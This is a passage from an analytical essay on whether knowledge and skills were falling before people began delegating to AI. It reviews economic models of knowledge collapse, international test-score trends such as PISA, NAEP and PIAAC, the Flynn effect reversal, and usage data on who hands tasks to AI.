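According to Proposition 7, the tipping point rises as AI becomes more accurate and falls when more people pool their knowledge. A society can therefore end up below it without losing any knowledge, because the tipping point itself can rise. This makes it harder to say whether decline came before delegation. A society that lost knowledge before AI arrived will fall below the tipping point sooner than one that did not, but improvements in AI may be the cause in either case.

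An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that halving the reward for effort cuts effort to a sixteenth. The dividing line of 4 also depends on how the model turns effort into shared knowledge. In the basic version, contributions rise in proportion to effort. In an extension where doubling a person's effort raises their contribution by only about 40%, the dividing line moves to 8. Collapse becomes less likely because even a little effort then adds a lot when knowledge is scarce.

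### A ban followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a regulator who can add noise to the AI's advice in the elastic case. Under the best lasting policy, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people must rely on their own effort and general knowledge can recover. Once there is enough general knowledge, the regulator permits AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare. A society that already has plenty of general knowledge can start with the cap.

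The policy works only if the society starts above the tipping point that applies when there is no AI. Below that point, knowledge continues to fall even under a complete ban. This bears directly on the decline-first view, because such a society would have been heading for collapse before AI arrived.

A society may start with a level of knowledge between the tipping point without AI and the higher one with it. It would recover if AI did not exist, and it would also have been safe with AI if it had started with more knowledge, so both the low start and the delegation are necessary for its collapse. If the real world is like this, there is no good way to say which is the main cause, though a government could still ask which is easier to change.

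In the toy model, which allows recovery from any level, a complete ban on delegation would raise capacity from 0.27 to the tipping point of 0.5 in 8 years. The same recovery would take 13 years if delegation were limited to 20% of decisions.

A regulator who tried to set AI accuracy at the level that maximises welfare would have little room for error. In very large communities with elastic effort, that level is more than 80% of the accuracy at which the high-knowledge state disappears, and nobody knows where either level lies. Enlarging the pool of people who share knowledge is safer, because in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. However, the accuracy at which the high-knowledge state disappears grows only with the logarithm of the community's size.

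### Knowledge from other sources

The weakest part of the basic model is its assumption that all general knowledge is a by-product of people working on their own cases. The model has no university departments, weather stations or public laboratories, and nobody in it is paid to find things out for everyone else.

Any steady inflow from such a source changes the result. A society with no general knowledge would start to acquire some, so zero would no longer be a steady state. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for synthetic data, meaning information that AI systems generate without human effort. The mathematics would be the same for a publicly funded laboratory whose output did not depend on how hard anyone else worked. There may still be a low steady state and a high one, so the starting level may still matter, but "collapse" would then mean getting stuck with less knowledge rather than none,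 and how much less would depend on the size of the inflow.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) argues that the original model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes nothing directly to general knowledge, and it adds a term for that contribution to a simplified version of the model. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has added structures that any biologist can use. AI could also help a developer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that each hour of human effort yields more shared knowledge. If these effects are large enough, better AI increases the stock of general knowledge, and the collapse region shrinks or disappears.

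The original paper considers one such benefit, which is that AI may also help people pool what they know. Even then, the high level of knowledge falls towards zero as AI accuracy grows without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough to compensate. Acemoglu and colleagues think synthetic data helps most where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. A machine can't check general knowledge about how to run a school or judge a witness in this way, so a society could gain general knowledge quickly in mathematics while losing it in public administration.

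Kallel and El Louadi also object that elasticity, on which collapse depends, has never been measured, and that a single figure for everyone hides important differences between fields. A surgeon who stops studying cases risks a lawsuit and the loss of a licence, while someone asking a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet risks nothing. Effort could therefore be inelastic in surgery and very elastic in casual problem-solving, in which case only some fields would have tipping points. The drop in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared is consistent with elastic effort but does not show how elastic it is.

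One test that Kallel and El Louadi propose does not fit the original model by Acemoglu and colleagues, however. They expect AI advice to get worse in fields where general knowledge has eroded, and would count it against the theory if that never happened. In the original model, the accuracy of AI advice is constant, and the advice about each patient becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to act on it. Advice that stayed accurate would therefore be evidence against Kallel and El Louadi's version of the feedback but not against the original.

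### Apprentices and the price of machines

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working beside someone who already has it. For example, a junior lawyer drafts contracts for a senior one and in return learns how to handle a difficult client. If a machine drafts the contracts, the firm has less reason to hire the junior lawyer.

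A September 2025 version of the paper contains a clear tipping point in the starting level of knowledge. Novices accept low wages if they can learn a lot, so knowledgeable experts can hire them cheaply and train many. When experts know little, novices want higher wages, so experts favor machines and the next generation of experts knows even less. In one worked example, the tipping point is a knowledge stock of 2.04. An economy that starts at 2.09 accumulates knowledge indefinitely, while one that starts at 1.99 loses it until only a minimum of skill remains.

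As in the other models, the starting level of knowledge matters only within a range. In that example, learning breaks down whatever the starting level if machines cost less than 1 unit per task, and survives whatever the starting level if they cost more than 2. Between those costs, learning survives only if the economy starts with enough knowledge, and the amount it needs rises as machines get cheaper. In rough calculations for AI, Ide estimates the loss at between 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points of economic growth a year, which is far from a collapse but adds up over a generation.

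Innovation can prevent a collapse in this model, much as outside sources of knowledge do in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. If each generation has enough good ideas of its own, learning never breaks down, whatever machines cost.

Ide rebuilt the model for the June 2026 version. Novices can now see who the best experts are and compete to work for them. Long-run growth depends on how many novices those experts train and on how many exceptionally skilled people the economy has at the start. Automation can slow growth without reducing the number of entry-level jobs if it moves novices from the best mentors to weaker ones. The starting level that matters in this version is the supply of outstanding experts, which a national average could easily fail to reflect, since test scores could fall in a country that still has plenty of superb surgeons.

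### When a late start becomes a different ending

Nguyen (2026), in *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*, models a research system in which recycled material, much of it written by AI, accumulates alongside new findings. Reviewers, shared benchmarks and detection tools separate the two. Nguyen calls this ability epistemic capital, which is close to the part of epistemic capacity that checks claims. Everyone benefits from good peer review whether or not they pay for it, so in the unregulated version of the model nobody does. The publicly available part of this capital then shrinks by at least 3% a year, and faster as recycled material makes up more of the total.

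Without intervention, after about 15 years epistemic capital falls below the level at which screening can still protect the research system. After about 24 years, the share of new findings falls below its own threshold, and new knowledge starts to shrink. Once a society has crossed both thresholds, no policy in the model can restore its ability to screen.

The simulations begin with 85% new material. Nguyen also tried starting shares from 70% to 95%. With a lower share, both crossings happened earlier, but their order stayed the same, and so did the final outcome when there was no intervention. On the face of it, this counts against claim 4.

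The starting level of knowledge can change the outcome if a government can intervene. Suppose a society begins with epistemic capital of 0.6 on Nguyen's scale, where the baseline is 0.7. A rough calculation from the model's decay rates, holding the threshold fixed, suggests that this society would first cross the threshold around year 11 or 12, three or four years earlier than the baseline society. If both start funding serious peer review in year 13, the policy comes in time for the baseline society but too late for the other. The earlier crossing changes the outcome because the policy starts on a fixed date. This may be the most realistic way for the starting level to matter, since it doesn't require the feedback between capacity and delegation to have a special shape. It does require a point after which intervention no longer works, which is built into Nguyen's model.

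In the model, a decline can also go unnoticed because weak evaluators mistake recycled work for new work. By the second crossing, official figures would show new knowledge growing by 2.7% a year when it was really shrinking by about 1%. But this depends on the society using its own evaluators. Nguyen acknowledges that benchmarks and detection tools from a country that had kept its epistemic capital could make recovery possible. The model excludes this possibility because it contains only one economy.

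The model's results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that AI speeds up recycled work more than original work. If it does not, the downward spiral reverses and the share of new findings rises. This assumption becomes harder to defend as AI systems produce more original mathematics and science. The second is that epistemic capital decays faster as recycled material accumulates. Without this acceleration, the first crossing comes in about year 23, and the nine-year gap between the crossings nearly disappears.

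### A model of individual minds

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) takes two variables from psychology: a person's fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge built up through learning. In the model, each supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken that support in either direction.

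In one worked case, AI weakens the contribution that reasoning makes to knowledge. The effect grows with K₀, the part of AI's capability that does not depend on human ability. When K₀ is between 8.84 and 11.98, the model has both a tipping point and a healthy stable state. At 11.98 the two merge and disappear, and above that value no stable state with a positive level of knowledge remains. The range is narrow, since with human abilities at their baseline, K₀ could rise to about 48 before AI reached the maximum the model allows.

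Outcomes can be better in settings where AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the benefit is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities decline. If it is up to 1.9 times as large, knowledge improves while reasoning declines, and beyond that both improve. Jolakoski and colleagues varied these effects systematically instead of estimating them, and they know of no multi-year record of human thinking under sustained AI use from which to estimate them. Their model also covers only individual ability and leaves out institutions such as laboratories, newspapers and courts.

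### Which assumptions have data behind them

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Evidence about its size |
|---|---|---|
| Sahoo | Lost capacity never grows back | None. The annual loss rates come from loosely related literature |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Effort responds very strongly to its reward, and little general knowledge comes from elsewhere | Nobody has measured the elasticity. AI clearly adds some general knowledge, but nobody knows how much compared with the effort it displaces |
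| Ide | Novices learn by doing work that machines can take over | Studies find fewer junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI. Nobody has tracked which mentors the affected novices end up with |
| Nguyen | AI favours recycled work, and evaluators get worse as it accumulates | Researchers have estimated the spread of AI-written text. How far it damages evaluators' judgment has no direct measurement |
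| Jolakoski and colleagues | AI weakens the links between reasoning and knowledge | None. The strength and direction of the effect are free choices |

Nguyen's model has the most data behind it. It draws on Liang and colleagues (2025), who estimated that language models had modified 22.5% of computer-science abstracts by September 2024, up from 2.3% in November 2022. But an abstract that a researcher polished with a chatbot may report a new finding, so the figure could overstate the amount of recycled work.

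Nguyen sets the rate at which epistemic capital decays using data from a group of microbiology journals, whose editors contacted an average of 4.8 potential reviewers per manuscript in 2016 and 6.8 in 2022. Reviewers may have become harder to find because there were more papers, rather than because scientists were worse at judging them. If the figures do reflect a loss of evaluative capacity, almost all of it happened before ChatGPT existed. One of the key numbers in a model of the damage AI does to knowledge would then be based on a decline that was already under way.

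## Whether skills and knowledge were falling before AI assistants spread

Several tests of individual skills go back far enough to check claim 1, that epistemic capacity was falling before large-scale delegation began. AI assistants can hardly have caused a decline before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By then, teenagers' reading was clearly getting worse in many rich countries. The evidence for adults and for other skills is weaker or mixed.

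### Fifteen-year-olds

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has run it since 2000. The latest round, in 2025, covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies.

Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores by 22, according to the OECD (2026). Students of the age tested typically gain about 20 points in a year, so the reading loss equals roughly a year and a half of school. Participants outside the OECD lost less, 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics.

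PISA scores in science, reading and mathematics began falling at different times. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the peak for science in 2009 and the peak for reading in 2012. Mathematics stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The OECD noted at the time of the 2018 results that the average reading score had already slipped back to about its 2006 level, so the decline had undone only a few years of slow improvement.

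Reading scores fell by about 14 points between the 2022 and 2025 tests, half of the decade's total loss. Most countries held the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out. The loss averaged 2 points a year from 2015 to 2022 and almost 5 points a year after that. Much of the decline in the 2025 results therefore came after ChatGPT's release and is not evidence of a decline before AI.

That doesn't mean AI was the cause. The students tested in 2025 were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began. Their science scores also held steady from 2022 to 2025, even though students can use chatbots for science homework as easily as for essays. But the reading losses were unusually concentrated among students from advantaged homes, who lost 20 points between 2022 and 2025 while disadvantaged students lost 4. Better-off students may have started using chatbots sooner, or their parents may have become more relaxed about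 attendance once they could work from home. The PISA averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### American schoolchildren

The case that decline came first relies heavily on two detailed records from the United States. The older one is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students across the country. *Anatomy of a ‘Learning Recession’* (Mahnken, 2026) reports that fourth- and eighth-graders gained the equivalent of two grade levels in mathematics from 1990 to 2015. Chalkbeat's *Kids are in a ‘reading recession’ as test scores continue to decline* (2026) dates the fall in reading scores to 2013 for eighth-graders and 2015 for fourth-graders.

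A separate NAEP series for 13-year-olds goes back to the 1970s. Its latest round ran from October to December 2022, so nearly all of the change it recorded came before AI assistants. *No 'Green Shoots' of Academic Recovery* (2023), from the federal education statistics agency NCES, reports that mathematics scores had fallen 9 points since the 2019–20 school year, the largest drop in the series, and reading scores had fallen 4. The weakest readers scored lower than their counterparts in 1971.

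The newer record is the Education Scorecard, whose May 2026 edition is by Daniel Dewey, Erin Fahle, Thomas Kane, Sean Reardon and Douglas Staiger. States set their own tests, so scores are hard to compare between states. The researchers therefore put about 70 million students' state test results, for grades 3 to 8 from 2009 to 2025, on a common national scale, as Donald (2026) explains in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*. A dozen states, including New York and Illinois, are missing because of data limitations.

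The Education Scorecard team dates the start of what it calls a "learning recession" to 2013. In the two years before the pandemic, reading scores fell as fast per year as they did during it. According to AEI's *Education Scorecard Looks Beyond Recovery* (2026), 83% of districts scored lower in reading in 2025 than in 2015, and a third had lost at least a whole grade level. About 70% of districts scored lower in mathematics.

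PISA shows a different pattern for American reading. The US score fell 14 points between 2022 and 2025, but the OECD's trend line for the whole decade falls by only 7. If both figures are right, the score must have been rising slightly before 2022. US mathematics fell mostly before 2022, with a ten-year trend line that drops 10 points and a decline of only 2 points after 2022. So two well-run tests of American adolescents give conflicting results on whether reading was falling before AI. NAEP and the Scorecard cover somewhat younger students and use different questions, but it isn't obvious why either difference would reverse the direction of the trend. The conflict weakens the American case for claim 1.

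### The "U-shaped recovery"

The Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026) reports that districts with the richest and the poorest students improved most between 2022 and 2025, while those in the middle improved least. The U describes differences by district income, not a fall and rise in scores over time. A rise while AI was spreading would count against both the view that AI is damaging learning and the view that schools were locked into decline. The richest districts had money of their own, and the poorest had received most of the federal pandemic relief, without which their average would have stayed at its 2022 level.

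From 2022 to 2024, mathematics scores rose as fast as they had before 2013. Reading scores kept falling until 2024 and showed the first signs of reversing in 2025.

The mathematics rebound is evidence against the simplest version of the view that delegation to AI caused the decline, in which the arrival of chatbots damages learning in general. Mathematics homework is easy to hand to a chatbot, yet mathematics recovered first. The rebound is weak evidence against subtler versions, because the children in the data are roughly 8 to 14, many of them probably used AI little, and relief money and the return to ordinary classrooms could have hidden some harm.

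The rebound does not refute claim 1 either, which requires scores to fall and stay down. Michigan Public's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026) reports that no state has returned to its 2013 level and only Louisiana has regained its 2019 level in both subjects. The rebound does count against the idea that ten years of decline had left schools unable to recover. By March 2026, 42 states had adopted laws or policies on evidence-based reading instruction, and every state that improved in reading between 2022 and 2025 was carrying out comprehensive reforms of this kind. Florida and Arizona also reformed but have yet to turn around, so the reforms do not guarantee improvement. Still, epistemic capacity includes noticing a mistake and trying to correct it, even when that takes ten years.

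### Adults

The share of U.S. adults at the lowest literacy levels (Level 1 or below) rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024). Writers who argue that the decline came before AI assistants spread quote this figure most often. It comes from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), another OECD survey, which tests people aged 16 to 65 on reading and numeracy tasks from everyday life. Over the same period, the average U.S. literacy score fell from 271 to 258, and the average numeracy score fell from 255 to 249.

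AI assistants can be ruled out as the cause. Interviewers collected the American data between 1 September 2022 and 16 June 2023 (NCES, *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*). ChatGPT was released three months into that period, and people don't lose the ability to compare two paragraphs after a few months of using a chatbot.

It is harder to say when the fall began. Price's *New Data* (2019), citing an NCES release, reported that between the first round in 2012–14 and 2017, literacy rose among adults who had not finished high school and fell among those who had finished but gone no further. USAFacts' *Which states have the highest and lowest adult literacy rates?* reports that the drop after 2017 was the first statistically significant one. The survey therefore supports a fall that began between 2017 and 2023, a period that includes the pandemic, but offers little support for one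 that began in 2013.

The jump is also too large to come from younger people replacing older ones. Over six years, only about an eighth of the people in a 16-to-65 age range are replaced this way. For that alone to raise the low-literacy share by 9 percentage points, the share would have to be about 75 points higher among those who entered the range than among those who aged out, which is plainly impossible. Immigration is not an obvious explanation either, since the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) finds that the low-literacy group's mix of native-born and foreign-born people was stable between 2012 and 2023. Either many adults who could read reasonably well in 2017 had become worse at it by 2023, or the way their reading was measured had changed.

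I expect part of the 9-point fall to be real and part to come from how the survey was done. In the first cycle, people took the test on a laptop or, if they preferred, on paper, and about a quarter chose paper. In the second, everyone used a tablet, and the test included more digital texts and more texts drawn from several sources. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* explains that many questions appeared in both cycles, which lets statisticians link the scales, and that field trials supported the comparison. That makes a large error less likely, but it doesn't correct for low participation, which left the American survey short of its target sample.

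Elsewhere, trends among adults varied. Literacy rose in 2 of the 27 countries and economies in both cycles, held steady in 14 and fell in 11. Numeracy rose in 8 and fell in 7. The largest literacy losses were in Poland (31 points), Lithuania (28) and Korea (23), though the OECD urges caution about Poland's result because many respondents there answered in unusual patterns.

Adults' and teenagers' reading scores often moved in opposite directions within the same country, so those countries can't be described as simply getting better or worse at reading. Finnish adults gained 15 points in literacy over 11 years, while Finnish 15-year-olds had one of the steepest reading declines in PISA. Korean adults' scores fell, but Korean teenagers still rank near the top of the world. A low score at 15 doesn't determine a person's adult level, since in many countries, including Finland, people's literacy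 keeps improving through their twenties.

The average also doesn't show the widening gap between strong and weak readers. In most countries, the weakest tenth of adults got worse at reading while the top tenth improved, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). A town with this pattern might still have an excellent water chemist, but fewer residents who could understand the chemist's report.

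### The Flynn effect and its reversal

Average intelligence test scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a pattern named the Flynn effect after James Flynn. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found gains of nearly three IQ points a decade. The gains were larger on unfamiliar reasoning problems than on learned knowledge, and they had slowed in recent decades.

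In several rich countries, the rise in test scores has since stopped or reversed. The best evidence on why comes from Norway, where the army tested almost every young man. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. Two suggested explanations were that less able parents were having more children and that immigration had changed the population.

*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) tested these ideas by comparing brothers born between 1962 and 1991. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have children can't produce a trend between older and younger brothers. The rise, turning point and fall in scores all appeared within families. Something in Norwegian boys' environment must therefore have changed, though the comparison doesn't identify what.

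The Norwegian decline began with men born in the mid-1970s, who took the test in the early 1990s, long before smartphones or chatbots. This is a very clear case of decline before AI, but it covers only men in one country and one kind of test. Norwegians aged 16 to 24 also did better in literacy in the latest PIAAC cycle than in the first.

American results depend on which ability is tested. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) examined scores from about 394,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, completing visual patterns and continuing series of letters and numbers, but rose for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. The participants were volunteers, so a change in who visited the website, or in how hard they tried, could account for part of these trends.

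Flynn doubted that the earlier gains meant people had become that much more intelligent. He thought they had largely become more used to abstract problems. If he was right, the later fall in scores may not mean an equally large loss of intelligence.

### Lower effort or lower skill

Students face no consequences for doing badly on PISA, so teenagers may have stopped trying. Some evidence supports this. In most countries, students reported less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. According to one OECD chapter, the share of "hasty readers", who answer simple questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, although the overview in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives 9%.

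Other evidence suggests that falling effort does not explain the trend. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* finds that in most cases scores fell more among students who took reading in the first hour, whereas tiredness or boredom should have made the fall steeper in the second. Students were also slightly less likely than before to tick the same answer throughout a questionnaire, a common sign of not paying attention. The students who sat the reading test also sat the science test, where the average score barely changed after 2022. A general loss of effort should have lowered science scores too.

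The questions that gave students the most trouble had long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, success fell most on tasks that involved evaluating a text or combining information from several places, and least on tasks that involved finding a single fact. It is hard to tell whether a student who skims a long text is unable to read it or unwilling to. The distinction may matter little for epistemic capacity if the student also skims contracts and ballot measures, but it matters a great deal if the student skims only on tests that don't count.

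Changes in who takes PISA explain some of the falls in scores outside rich countries. Cambodia, Morocco, Paraguay and several other countries have brought many more poor and rural teenagers into school, and therefore into the test. In Paraguay, the average reading score fell, but the score reached by the best-performing quarter of all 15-year-olds did not. But in OECD countries, changes in the student population do not account for the overall decline.

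Türkiye, Cambodia and the Philippines improved in all three subjects over the decade, and Chinese Taipei improved in reading from an already high level. Whether a country appears to have declined can also depend on the starting year. Scotland's reading score fell from 526 in 2000 to 488 in 2025, but the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* reports no statistically significant difference between 2025 and 2006, 2009, 2015 or 2022.

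### Political knowledge and conspiracy belief

The surveys do not show that people knew less about politics or believed more conspiracy theories by 2022. At least one of these changes should have appeared if the decline in reading and arithmetic had already damaged public understanding.

Pew Research Center (2007), in *Public Knowledge of Current Affairs Little Changed by News and Information Revolutions*, repeated questions from 1989. The share of Americans who could name the vice president had fallen from 74% to 69%, while the share who knew which party controlled the House of Representatives had risen from 68% to 76%. Overall, knowledge was roughly unchanged after nearly two decades in which cable news and the internet arrived, though one might have hoped for improvement because education levels had risen.

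Later results are no worse. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's annual civics survey, 26% of American adults could name all three branches of government in 2016, 56% could in 2021 and 47% in 2022. These swings are too large to come from slow changes in schooling. They probably owe more to how often the branches were in the news, since two impeachments and a contested election took place between 2016 and 2021.

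*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski et al., 2022) examined American belief in 46 conspiracy theories, in some cases over half a century, and belief in six theories in six European countries. It also tracked Americans' general tendency to see conspiracies from 2012 to 2021. Some theories gained believers and others lost them, but the study found no systematic increase on any of these measures. The effect of conspiracy theories on politics may still have changed, since a belief held by the same number of people can do more damage if officials act on it.

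### Competing explanations for the fall in scores

The Scorecard team favours two causes, though it acknowledges lacking firm causal evidence for either. The first is the end of strict school accountability. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American schools faced penalties if their students did badly on yearly tests. The federal government began releasing states from these rules in 2012, and Congress replaced the law in 2015. This change fits the timing of the American decline well, but it can't explain why scores also fell in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, which never had the law.

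According to the Washington Examiner's *Most students lag half a grade behind in reading scores*, Kane cites those three countries as a reason to suspect social media, the team's other candidate, and adds that the heaviest users tend to have the lowest scores. That correlation is weak evidence, because students may spend more time on their phones because they struggle at school. PISA data show a similar correlation between digital distraction and lower science scores in 59 of 82 education systems, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026). Early studies of school phone bans, which come closer to testing cause, find small positive effects.

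Two facts are evidence against screens as the main cause. Phones spread almost everywhere, but reading scores held up far better in Japan and Britain than in Finland or the Netherlands. OECD mathematics scores did not fall until after 2018, when most teenagers in rich countries had already owned a smartphone for years.

The pandemic fits the decline in mathematics much better than the decline in reading, which it can't have started. The steep fall in mathematics came between the 2018 and 2022 rounds. The length of school closures doesn't predict how scores changed afterwards. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020 and lost 21 points in reading between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and saw no significant change. Student absence may have done more lasting harm than closures. In the United States, 23% of students were chronically absent in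 2024–25, compared with 15% before the pandemic.

A change in reading habits would explain why reading fell further than science and why students struggled most with long texts. Across the OECD, students' enjoyment of reading declined between 2009 and 2018, and parents' answers suggest that their own interest was falling too. But poor readers enjoy reading less, so weaker skills could have caused part of the decline in enjoyment.

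The OECD treats such causes as complementary, which is sensible but hard to test. Screens matter most to the dispute over timing, because any harm from social media supports claim 1 only if recommendation algorithms don't count as delegation to AI.

### How much of the decline came before AI

Whether teenagers' reading was already falling before AI assistants spread depends on the country. The table compares the OECD's ten-year reading trend with the change since 2022. The last column is approximate because the trend is a fitted line, not the difference between two scores.

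| Country | Reading trend, 2015–2025 | Change, 2022–2025 | When the loss came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | −64 | −14 | Mostly before AI assistants |
| Netherlands | −62 | −18 | Mostly before |
| Finland | −55 | −16 | Mostly before |
| Germany | −44 | −15 | Mostly before |
| Canada | −36 | −17 | About half before |
| Latvia | −51 | −45 | Mostly after |
| United States | −7 | −14 | After, though NAEP shows an earlier fall |
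| Türkiye | +34 | +16 | No loss |

For the OECD as a whole, about half of the fall in reading scores since 2015 came before AI assistants spread. In mathematics, about 13 of the 22 points lost came before then, and nearly all of those 13 were lost after 2018. Science scores had been falling slowly since 2009 and have hardly changed since 2022.

There is good evidence that adult literacy fell before AI assistants spread in about 11 of 27 countries, though the measured American decline is probably overstated. Norwegian men's test scores had been falling since the early 1990s. Political knowledge showed no lasting fall by 2022, and belief in conspiracy theories showed no lasting rise. Claim 1 is therefore true of reading among the young in much of northern Europe, and plausible for reading in American schools. These tests fall well short of showing that it is true of the epistemic capacity of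 whole societies.

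## Whether people with weaker knowledge or judgment delegate more to AI

The fall in teenagers' reading before 2022 supports the decline-first view only if weaker knowledge or judgment leads people to delegate more (claim 2). Richer and better-educated places use AI more, but that is a measure of adoption, not of how much each user delegates. Where fewer people use AI, those who do are more likely to hand over whole tasks, and students who know less about AI say they would let it do more of their work. All of this evidence is correlational so far.

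### Who uses AI

In its September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use per person scores 1. Israel scored 7, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Countries with 1% more income per working-age person had about 0.7% more use. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes the company's claim that income explains these differences well. Richer countries also have better internet access and more office jobs, which make a chatbot more useful.

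Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's messages. People used Claude more in countries and American states where the messages required more schooling. But among the states, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for income and for other features of how people used Claude. The estimate is only a rough guide to a person's education, since a professor who asks for a pancake recipe will score low.

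The gap in AI use between countries is not closing. The 20 heaviest-using countries accounted for 48% of use, adjusted for population, in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier (Anthropic, 2026). Among US businesses, one in four in the information sector used AI in August 2025, about ten times the rate among hotels and restaurants, according to the Census Bureau.

Claim 2 compares people who have the same access to AI and similar work to do. A Nigerian shopkeeper and an Israeli programmer differ in both, so these figures are not strong evidence against the claim. They would be if the claim were about adoption.

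### Who hands over whole tasks

Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user gives Claude a task and leaves it to finish with little discussion. In the other main type, augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude or asks it for explanations or feedback.

In the September 2025 data, a larger share of conversations was automated in low-use countries. Differences in tasks could have explained this, but the pattern remained after the researchers subtracted the automation expected from each country's mix of tasks. Each extra point on the usage index was associated with about 3 percentage points less automation. On that estimate, a country with India's level of use would have an automated share about 10 percentage points higher than one with the American level, given the same tasks.

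In November 2025, Anthropic again found that users in high-use countries left fewer decisions to Claude. The pattern was not statistically significant among American states, but a real link would be harder to detect with only 50 states, whose incomes differ much less than those of countries.

The country pattern is in the direction claim 2 predicts, but it may come from selection. Where few people use Claude, its users are unusual. Anthropic notes that early adopters with technical work still dominate the user base in poorer countries, and their habits are a poor guide to the judgment of the whole population. The automated share also doesn't show how carefully people check the results.

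Two other results from the same series are relevant to claim 2. People who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less fully, by 8.7 percentage points according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Claude also rated their conversations as successful more often, by about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same task. Users may learn that working closely with the model gets better results. Or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving only the more skilled to be counted.

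The other result is less favourable to claim 2. In the November 2025 data, the automated share was about the same for tasks with simple messages and tasks with sophisticated ones. If less educated users delegated more fully and wrote simpler messages, the tasks with simple messages should have had more automation.

### People who know less about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) is the best-known evidence for claim 2. The researchers measured AI literacy, meaning how much a person knows about AI, mostly with multiple-choice tests. Receptivity is a person's inclination to use AI. In an online poll of 301 people, 64% expected those who knew more about AI to want it more. In six of the seven studies, people who knew less were more receptive, and in the seventh the result depended on the task.

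The last column of the table, calculated from the published statistics, gives the percentage of the variation in receptivity that differences in AI literacy can account for.

| Sample | What counted as receptivity | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | About a third |
| 234 undergraduates | How much of a writing assignment they would give to AI | 5% |
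| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans, chosen to resemble the population | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | 4% |
| 1,006 online participants | Preferring AI to a human for ten tasks | Direction depends on the task |

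The country result is the strongest, but it comes from an opinion survey in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It also conflicts with the usage data, since people in countries with less AI expertise had a better opinion of AI, but people in richer countries went on to use Claude more. A favourable attitude evidently doesn't lead to much use when people lack money, an internet connection or a job where AI is useful.

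Only the study of undergraduates comes close to measuring depth of delegation. The students saw a sample essay by ChatGPT and chose how they would use such a tool for four assignments. The five options were not using it, taking ideas from it, taking a first draft from it, having it write the whole assignment and then checking the facts, and having it write the whole assignment and submitting the text unchanged. For each extra question a student got right on a 25-question AI test, the average answer was 0.05 steps closer to not using the tool. A student who got ten fewer right would therefore be about half a step closer to submitting the tool's text unchanged.

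The difference is small, and the students were only describing what they would do. The scale also combines whether students would use the tool with how heavily they would use it, and less knowledgeable students were more likely to say they would use it at all. More than 40% of the students failed an attention check, though the result held when the researchers excluded them.

Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI find it magical and are drawn to it by awe. In one study, less knowledgeable participants rated AI as less capable and feared it more, yet were still keener on it. If awe draws them to AI, that would be worrying, because they would not be choosing it for its accuracy. But in the sample chosen to resemble the American population, the sense of magic accounted for only between a tenth and a third of the link between knowing less about AI and being keener on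 it.

The last study suggests that people who know more about AI are more selective about when they use it, rather than simply more reluctant. People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for tasks that seem to need human traits such as feelings or a sense of humour, while people who knew more were more willing to use it for tasks that need logic or calculation. If AI is better suited to logic and calculation, this is the pattern we would expect from good judgment about delegation.

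### A second look at the usage study

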